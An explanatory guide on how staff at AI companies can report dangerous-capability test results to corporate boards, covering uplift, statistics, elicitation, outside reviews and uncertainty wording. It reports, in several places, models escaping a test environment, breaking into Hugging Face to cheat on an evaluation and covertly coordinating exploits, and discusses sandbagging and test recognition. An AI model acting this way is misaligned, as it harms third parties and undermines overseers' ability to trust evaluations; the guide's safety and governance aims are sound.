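# How technical staff should report an alarming AI capability result to a non-technical board

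## The result, the board and the two ways a warning fails

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Specialists run the tests, mostly before the company releases a model and sometimes while it is still training one. When they find something serious, the decision about how to respond can go to the board of directors, which has final authority over the company's management. Many directors have spent their careers in finance, law or general management. They cannot repeat the test or judge its design, so they depend on the specialists' account, which someone else has often interpreted before it reaches them.

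The specialists' task is to leave the directors with a belief about as strong as the evidence supports. This is hard because the same score can seem like a catastrophe or a laboratory curiosity, depending on who presents it and how.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can and cannot do, a definition close to the one in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The ability tested may be harmless, such as sorting documents. Dangerous abilities are harder to test because testers can't let a model try to break into a real bank, so they have to use substitutes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method. The company chooses a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that would open the way to severe harm. Testers then measure the model on "proxy tasks", which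 should give strong evidence of how close it is to the threshold. A proxy task can be a set of multiple-choice questions, or a trial in which people attempt a difficult job with the model's help. Thresholds are often rather abstract, and it is hard to say that a model has definitely reached one, so some companies set a test score that signals danger while the model is still some distance below the threshold. A capability result is whatever the testers find, either in a formal test or by watching the model at work.

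People readily confuse a capability result with a tendency, an incident or a harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that involved all four. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Carter Musheno recounts the case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The capability was finding and exploiting a vulnerability that nobody had known about. The tendency was the models' readiness to use it to cheat, which their operators had not intended. The incident was the break-in, and the harm was the compromise of Hugging Face's systems. If the models had found the same kind of vulnerability on a sealed practice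 network, as part of the exercise, OpenAI would have had only a capability result.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". With other tools or more time, a model may do much better or worse. A model's tendency, which researchers call its propensity, is what it does with its abilities when it has the choice. A model that has done something once in a test may seldom try it elsewhere, or may fail when it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against using the test alone to infer how often the model would try or whether it would succeed. Nobody can infer a model's propensity from its general strength either. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared the overall quality of a range of models with how safely they behaved when given harmful tools,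 and found almost no correlation (about 0.10). A model that always obeys can also be dangerous if the person it obeys is a criminal.

The vocabulary for incidents is fairly settled. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as a case where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has actually led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is a case where such harm has not happened but plausibly could, and near misses count as hazards. An alarming test result is usually a hazard. If staff call it an incident, the board will ask who was hurt and relax on learning that nobody was.

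A capability leads to harm only if someone uses it and has whatever else the harm requires. CSIS describes this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is made of what they already have, such as money, expertise, materials and access, and the model may add some of the missing rungs. A model that explains how to enrich uranium does not supply the centrifuges. Fewer of the rungs are physical in computer crime, so a capability there tends to be closer to the harm. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than with the other means they already have.

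### What a board does

A board of directors oversees a company, while management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs it. The board appoints the chief executive and can remove them. According to the OECD's Principles of Corporate Governance, which governments use as a benchmark for company law, the board guides strategy, monitors managers' performance and oversees risk management, and its members need to be able to exercise objective and independent judgement. Directors also have legal duties, which vary between jurisdictions.

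Most directors serve part-time. A full board typically meets for a few hours a few times a year and leaves the detailed work to small committees, such as those for audit or pay. Some companies also have a risk committee, though its name varies. For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards (measures that keep a capability from causing harm), and a board committee oversees those decisions.

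This arrangement is weak because directors get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to supervise, in papers those managers wrote or approved. A board can tell management to postpone a release, pay for outside testing or replace the chief executive. But it will not act on a problem if it has not heard of it, or if the problem was reported in a way that seemed to need no decision.

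*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from late November 2026, suggests that the trouble may start with executives, one level below the board. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other staff with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and multiple employees said executives seemed to have lost touch with how severe the risks were.

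An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also pointed to delays in the early training of a recent model, which had allowed time for more security work. As Mills reports them, neither reply addresses the complaint that executives had lost touch.

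The complaint is an impression held by unnamed staff, and executives may know exactly what their researchers think but weigh it differently. OpenAI's conduct in the preceding months also counts against the bleakest reading. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed "preliminary evidence" that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule this out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In late September, the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra,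 over security concerns that its own researchers had raised, and its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. So warnings do sometimes reach the people who decide on releases. But if even some of the employees who spoke to Axios are right, directors who rely on those executives are one step further from the evidence.

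### Hype and dismissal

A warning can fail by claiming more than the evidence supports, which is hype. It can also fail by dismissal, when someone treats a weak or early signal as no signal.

Accurate numbers can still produce hype, as an example from biology shows. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A director might hear this as "AI makes an amateur five times as likely to produce a virus", which exaggerates the result in two ways. First, odds differ from probabilities. If one person in ten succeeds with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds means that about one in three succeeds with the model. More importantly, the study measured whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could produce a virus. When 153 people tried the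 practical work in a laboratory, access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage task. Approving a model built in late 2026 because of this second finding would be the opposite mistake, since the trial tested older models and finding no significant effect does not show that there is none.

The events before the Hugging Face break-in show how a warning can be dismissed. According to one timeline that CSIS relays, the trouble began weeks earlier, when OpenAI accidentally gave some models in training impossible tasks. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. The decision may have looked more reasonable at the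 time than it does in hindsight, since engineers patch faults every day and most faults mean nothing more. Still, the outage was evidence of what these models would do when they couldn't complete a task honestly, and the patch dealt only with the route they had taken.

The evidence leaves room for both errors. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. A high score may therefore overstate the danger. A low score offers limited reassurance because, as Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They add that the risk from a worrying discovery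 depends largely on how the company responds, since it might escalate the matter quickly or play it down to pursue other priorities.

The audience may also have already made up its mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the technology, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing by fear. Yet the companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, and are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot see. A director may well share the critics' suspicion, and staff who expect this have a motive to overstate the warning or to tone it down until it sounds reasonable.

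### An invented result

The example used from here on is invented. A company has an unreleased AI model, and its security testers have set the model ten network intrusion exercises in a test range, a sealed-off network of practice machines. In each exercise, the model has to get into one machine, gain wider permissions, move on to other machines and reach a target. It completes six of the ten, up from one for its predecessor. The company's written capability threshold is half the exercises, so the new model has crossed it. Testing lasted one week, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks.

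No incident has occurred and nobody has been harmed. The result does not show whether the model could break into a real network with defenders watching it, whether it would ever try without instructions, or how much it would add to the tools criminals already have. The company does know that the model has passed the threshold the company itself set in advance for requiring stronger safeguards.

A hyped version for the board might read: "The new model can hack into companies on its own, and it is six times as dangerous as the last one." Nobody has tested the model against a company, and completing six times as many exercises does not make it six times as dangerous. A dismissive version might read: "The exercises were artificial, the model failed four of them, and we have only a week of data." All of that is true, but a short test is a weak reason for comfort because testers with more time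 often find abilities they missed in the first week.

Both failures can happen in the same meeting. Imagine that a tester alarms the directors with a recording of one successful run, in which the model takes over one machine after another in a few minutes. An executive then tells them that this was only a practice network and that safeguards will be in place by launch, and the meeting moves on. The recording shows one of the six successes and none of the four failures, so it makes the model look more reliable than it is. The reassurance depends on safeguards for which the directors have seen no evidence. The second error does not cancel the first, because the directors learn from neither the recording nor the reassurance that the model has crossed the company's own threshold with three weeks to go before release.

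## What evidence turns a test score into a warning

When a model completes six of ten intrusion exercises on a practice network, the directors need to know what could happen on a real one. The testers need separate evidence for each step in answering that. They first infer an ability from the score and then infer a harm that the ability could enable. They also have to work out who could cause that harm, which safeguards stand in the way, and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place.

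A warning takes less evidence than a reassurance. Staff can warn the board when every link in this chain is plausible, even if none is certain. To reassure the board, they only need to show that one link is broken, for example that the model lacks the ability, but they need strong evidence that it is. A week of testing may therefore be enough to justify a warning but far too little to declare the model safe.

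### From the score to the residual risk

A score is a count of successes under particular conditions. To interpret it, a reader needs the number of exercises and attempts, the time and tools the model had, and the rule for deciding whether it had completed an exercise. Chance, cheating or a faulty rule can each make the count misleading.

A test score usually reflects a narrower ability than its name suggests. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes a popular measure called the time horizon, which rates the tasks a model can do by how long they take a person. One of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate its precision and misread what it means. For example, a time horizon of five hours does not mean the model can work alone for five hours. In the invented example, the exercises measure whether the model can carry an intrusion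 from entry to target on an undefended network. "Hacking ability" would also include things the testers never tried, such as staying hidden from a security team. The testers would need exercises with active defenders to support the broader claim.

Next, someone has to describe a specific harm and write down its steps, because otherwise each director may imagine a different catastrophe, or none. Suppose the testers worry about ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The criminals have to get in, spread through the network, lock the files and collect the money. The exercises cover the first two steps. The result bears directly on the harm if real attacks usually fail at those steps, but it matters much less if most gangs fail at collecting the money. The testers may not know where attacks usually fail, but people who investigate real intrusions often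 do.

Who could cause the harm depends on what the model adds. An intelligence agency with its own experts may gain little from it, while a gang that can buy stolen passwords but has nobody skilled enough to use them might gain a lot. The best evidence of what the model adds is an uplift study, in which similar people attempt the same job, some with the model and others with only the tools they already have. Comparing the model's users with people who have no tools exaggerates the uplift, since criminals can already download hacking software. If the worry is that the model will act without instructions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, staff need evidence about the model's own behaviour.

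Safeguards deserve credit only to the extent that someone has tried to get past them and checked that they are working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic then revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. During those months, anyone who relied on the classifier was counting on some protection it didn't provide. In the invented example, the executive's promise of safeguards by launch is a plan. Evidence would be a record of skilled testers' attempts to make the finished product carry out an intrusion, including how often they succeeded. Even that would cover only the public product, whose safeguards do nothing if someone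 steals the model itself.

Residual risk is a judgement about the whole chain, and no single test measures it. The invented company has measured one ability directly and can make a reasonable case for the harm. It has no evidence yet about uplift or its safeguards, so it has no basis for calling the residual risk low or a catastrophe likely.

### What six out of ten can support

Ten exercises are few, and the model might have done better or worse on ten others like them. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of exercises and z equals 1.96, its two ends are:

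(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For six out of ten, the formula gives a midpoint of 57% and a margin of 26 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The predecessor's one out of ten gives about 2% to 40%. The overlap between these ranges doesn't settle whether the new model is better. Fisher's exact test assumes that the two models are equally good and that chance alone decided which of the 20 runs produced the seven successes. There are 77,520 ways to place seven successes among 20 runs, and 4,440 of them are at least as lopsided as six against one, which gives a probability, or p-value, of about 0.057.

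By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 0.05. An executive could therefore correctly tell the board that the improvement was "not statistically significant", but the directors would probably conclude, wrongly, that there was no improvement. The figure means that equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, not that there is a 6% chance the models are equal. A company that would lose more from a missed danger than from a false alarm has little reason to treat 0.05 as a strict cutoff. A statistician might add that the test should be paired, because both models attempted the same ten exercises. A paired test gives 0.0625 if the predecessor's one success is among the new model's six, and 0.125 if it isn't. The evidence for an improvement is fairly good in the first case and weaker in the second, and the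 testers can look up which applies.

The model completed more than half the exercises, which is above the company's threshold of half. The interval estimates how often the model would succeed on exercises of this kind more generally, and that rate could be below half.

More testing would help less than people expect. At the first week's pace, the three weeks left before release allow only 30 more exercises. If the model kept succeeding at the same rate, it would complete 24 of 40, and the interval would still run from about 45% to 74%. The lower end would pass 50% only after about 100 exercises in total. Waiting for certainty would therefore mean either postponing the release or going ahead without certainty, which is part of the case for acting before anyone has confirmed a threshold.

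The interval also covers only one source of error. It is valid only if the ten exercises are a fair sample of a larger set and the testers counted correctly. If the model had seen the answers beforehand, or lacked a tool it needed, the true rate could lie well outside the range.

### Errors that inflate a result

A model can score well because it has seen the answers. Companies train models on internet text, which may include published solutions to the test exercises. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, one of its test sets, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of these 64 tasks are among the 97 that METR used for its time-horizon benchmark. Testers can search for published solutions, or write new exercises and see whether the score falls. If two of the invented model's six successes had public walkthroughs,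 its score on the remaining exercises would be four out of eight, which is exactly at the threshold.

Grading errors can also inflate a score. An automatic grader that checks for a secret code hidden on the target machine will pass a model that found the code in a carelessly placed file. Someone has to read the record of each success, especially before the result goes to executives. But a tester who finds cheating shouldn't simply delete the success. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face for help with an evaluation, their score on it became meaningless, but the break-in was stronger evidence of dangerous ability than a good score would have been.

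A poor comparison can also make an ordinary result seem alarming. A score of six out of ten is less worrying if professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, average nine in the same time than if they average three. Comparisons with earlier models need equal conditions. If the evaluators gave the new model better tools or longer runs than its predecessor, some of the rise from one to six comes from those changes. They can check how much by rerunning the old model with the new set-up, which is usually quick because the exercises already exist.

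Testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, which is the right way to measure an ability. A director who hears only that result may assume any customer could get the same help. With the safeguards on, the model may refuse most of the requests. Staff should report both results, label each one, and say how hard anyone tried to get past the refusals.

### Errors that hide a danger

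Reporting only the safeguarded result causes the opposite mistake. A refusal shows only that the model did not help on that occasion, and someone who steals the model may be able to stop it from refusing. A tester who records refusals as failures will underestimate what the model can do.

Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason testers miss an ability. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, training or more attempts. Cases from 2025 and earlier show how much it can matter. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous abilities, but Meta's results had not justified ruling them out. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one of its models and 0.24 for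 the next. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older one. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would not have known that a much higher score might be possible.

A score can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. The 65% figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily try again, and the one-in-ten figure is more relevant if a first failure would alert the defenders. In the invented example, the testers should also check whether any of the four failures came from a time limit or a missing tool. If two did, and the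 model completed those exercises once the testers fixed the problem, the score would be eight out of ten.

A test that is too easy cannot show where a model's ability ends. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model generally outperformed an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested could do. METR could not establish the upper limit and said it would need more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on past trends, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make, such as misreading subtle instructions. The comparison with the earlier model suggested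 that progress was roughly on trend, which the raw scores could not have shown.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks a system only because it thinks the attack is part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risks from the company's models are low, but lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and make the exercises more realistic to see whether its behaviour changes. Finding no such remarks is only weak reassurance, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

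Simple counting mistakes can hide things too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about overall risk.

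### A trial with 153 novices

Biology offers the clearest evidence that a high test score does not guarantee a large uplift. In 2025, models beat experts on several written tests of biological knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial mentioned earlier, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no practical experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Both groups received four hours of training in using AI.

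Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

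Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79. A ratio above 1 would mean the AI group had the higher completion rate.

| Outcome | Difference with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
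| Pipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. For the main result, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

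Some of the other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and its success rate was significantly higher among people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% against 63%). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the team also designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the registered one because the team designed the analysis afterwards, but it uses more of the data.

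Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between written tests and practical results. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer, such as the incorrect DNA sequences the models often gave participants. Second, some of the skill needed is hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have failed to get the most out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

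The trial tested only older models and provides little evidence about trained biologists or about AI with specialised laboratory tools. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written in a public reply that the company has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the reply in October. Amodei was defending the company's safety record, so his remark cannot replace data from those trials, but it is a reason not to assume the 2025 result holds for newer models.

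The invented company's testers have measured what the model does in artificial conditions, much as the written biology tests did, but they have nothing like the laboratory trial. The gap between these two kinds of evidence may be smaller for computer crime, which needs less physical work, but the testers should still tell the board that they haven't measured uplift.

### Verdicts without reasons

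Even when a company has run good tests, its report may not explain why they support its conclusion. Critics made this complaint about the evaluation reports that the leading companies published in 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and published the results of four biology tests of its o3 model. The model scored so high on one test that OpenAI thought the test could measure little further improvement, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the threshold for giving such help, but did not explain why or what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that its Sonnet 4 model was weaker than Opus 4, which might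 have had dangerous abilities, but a weaker model could have them too.

These verdicts may all have been correct, but the complaint is that readers could not tell, because the reports did not explain how the results led to them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a similar objection to Anthropic's report on Opus 4: if the model were deceptive and dangerous, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but noticed that very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the report. The same question applies to any test result, because a result is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one.

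Companies have since published fuller arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk from harmful actions taken by the company's models on their own initiative was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR. The August 2026 report breaks its case into numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's defences would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known faults. Readers can now dispute a particular claim, which was hard to do with a list of scores. That answers much of the criticism of form, but a well-organised argument can still rest on weak evidence. METR said in its May review that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. It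 accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Some critics also doubt that better explanations would change much, because they expect companies to make the same decisions whatever the test results are. If they are right, the explanation matters even more to a board, which has the authority to decide differently and needs to see where the argument could fail. For the invented result, staff could briefly explain that the company set the threshold at half the exercises because its experts believed a model at that level could give real help to criminals, and that the testers would withdraw the warning if the successes turned out to depend on leaked answers. If nobody at the company can explain why the threshold is half, staff should tell the board that too.

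### What an outside check adds

An outside reviewer can notice when a conclusion has less support than its writers think. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the part of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers agreed with the report, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

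METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is more useful to a director than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, it will not stay low, since the company is working to make its next models more capable. The next thing to examine is therefore the safeguards that will have to keep the risk low as those abilities grow.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted that monitoring too much and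 had no way of finding out.

Outside testers often depend on the company for both access and information. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This is still a real check, because METR could withhold its approval, but it is weaker than a director might expect from the phrase "independent evaluation".

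Two further METR publications in November concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Such extensive redaction is avoidable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

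Small differences in wording can matter when readers can't see the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. The confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, though Anthropic thought an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public report would probably assume the figure was well below two.

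Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions, and without the evidence they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The argument is stronger inside a company, because worry about helping competitors doesn't justify keeping evidence from the company's own directors. Directors can ask for the unredacted report, and they can ask the outside reviewers which of the redacted parts mattered most.

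## How to state what is uncertain

A director who never sees the test records will remember a phrase or a number from the warning, such as "likely" or "a 70% chance". The director won't know how much evidence supports it unless the testers explain.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable staff judge something to be, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. Anyone who tosses an ordinary coin can say with high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. A tester who has no idea whether a model could break into a defended network, because nobody has tried it, might also say "fifty-fifty". More study won't improve the forecast for the coin, but a week of testing could move the tester's figure to 10% or 90%, and a board might sensibly postpone a decision until that testing is done. Directors who are given only the 50% figure can't tell which situation they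 are in.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tells its authors not to use the middle of the probability scale, "about as likely as not", when they don't know (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). They should instead rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these ratings support a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which readers should not treat as a probability. Agreement among a company's own testers needs care, because five testers who have all looked at the same ten runs will agree easily. Under the IPCC guidance, several independent lines of evidence count the most.

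US intelligence agencies also separate confidence from likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to explain what makes a judgement uncertain and, where appropriate, to name the signs that would change it. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If staff write "we have moderate confidence that the model is likely to succeed", a reader may think "moderate" lowers the probability, when it describes the evidence.

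The rule followed complaints from senior officials that such sentences were confusing, according to a paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University with information up to April 2019. Even with the rule, agencies still disagreed about what confidence meant, and most analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The researchers also point out that likelihood and confidence are separate but related. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but not almost certain with low confidence, because near certainty needs strong evidence. An executive who tells the board that harm is "very unlikely", and then admits that nobody has looked into it, is usually making the same mistake, because that claim also needs strong evidence.

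An earlier experiment suggests that readers get little from a confidence label alone. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency added percentages to some of its reports to show the probability that a judgement was right, and the letters A, B and C to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the agency surveyed 750 readers and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few cared for the letters, which the agency then dropped. The survey is weak evidence because so few replied, but the readers' response to the letters is understandable. A board member can do little with "confidence: B", but can learn what is wrong with the evidence and how to improve it from "We had one week, and we haven't checked whether the answers were online."

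### The same word on two scales

Both organisations tie their likelihood words to numbers, though not to the same ones.

| Term | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (ODNI), virtually certain (IPCC) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (ODNI), about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
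| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (ODNI), exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An American intelligence analyst using the ODNI's scale would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's would call it "about as likely as not". At 85%, the analyst would say "very likely" and the scientist only "likely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas the ODNI's ranges meet only at their ends.

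Even close allies use different scales. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the American ranges with those of Britain's Defence Intelligence and found that they differed for every phrase. In the British scale, "likely" meant 55–70% and "very likely" 75–85%, and some probabilities, such as 87%, had no phrase at all. An AI company may well employ some people who learned each scale and many who learned neither. It needs to choose one and show it to the directors, though experiments suggest that this alone won't be enough.

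### What readers take the words to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. He wondered whether they had spent months agreeing on wording that they understood differently.

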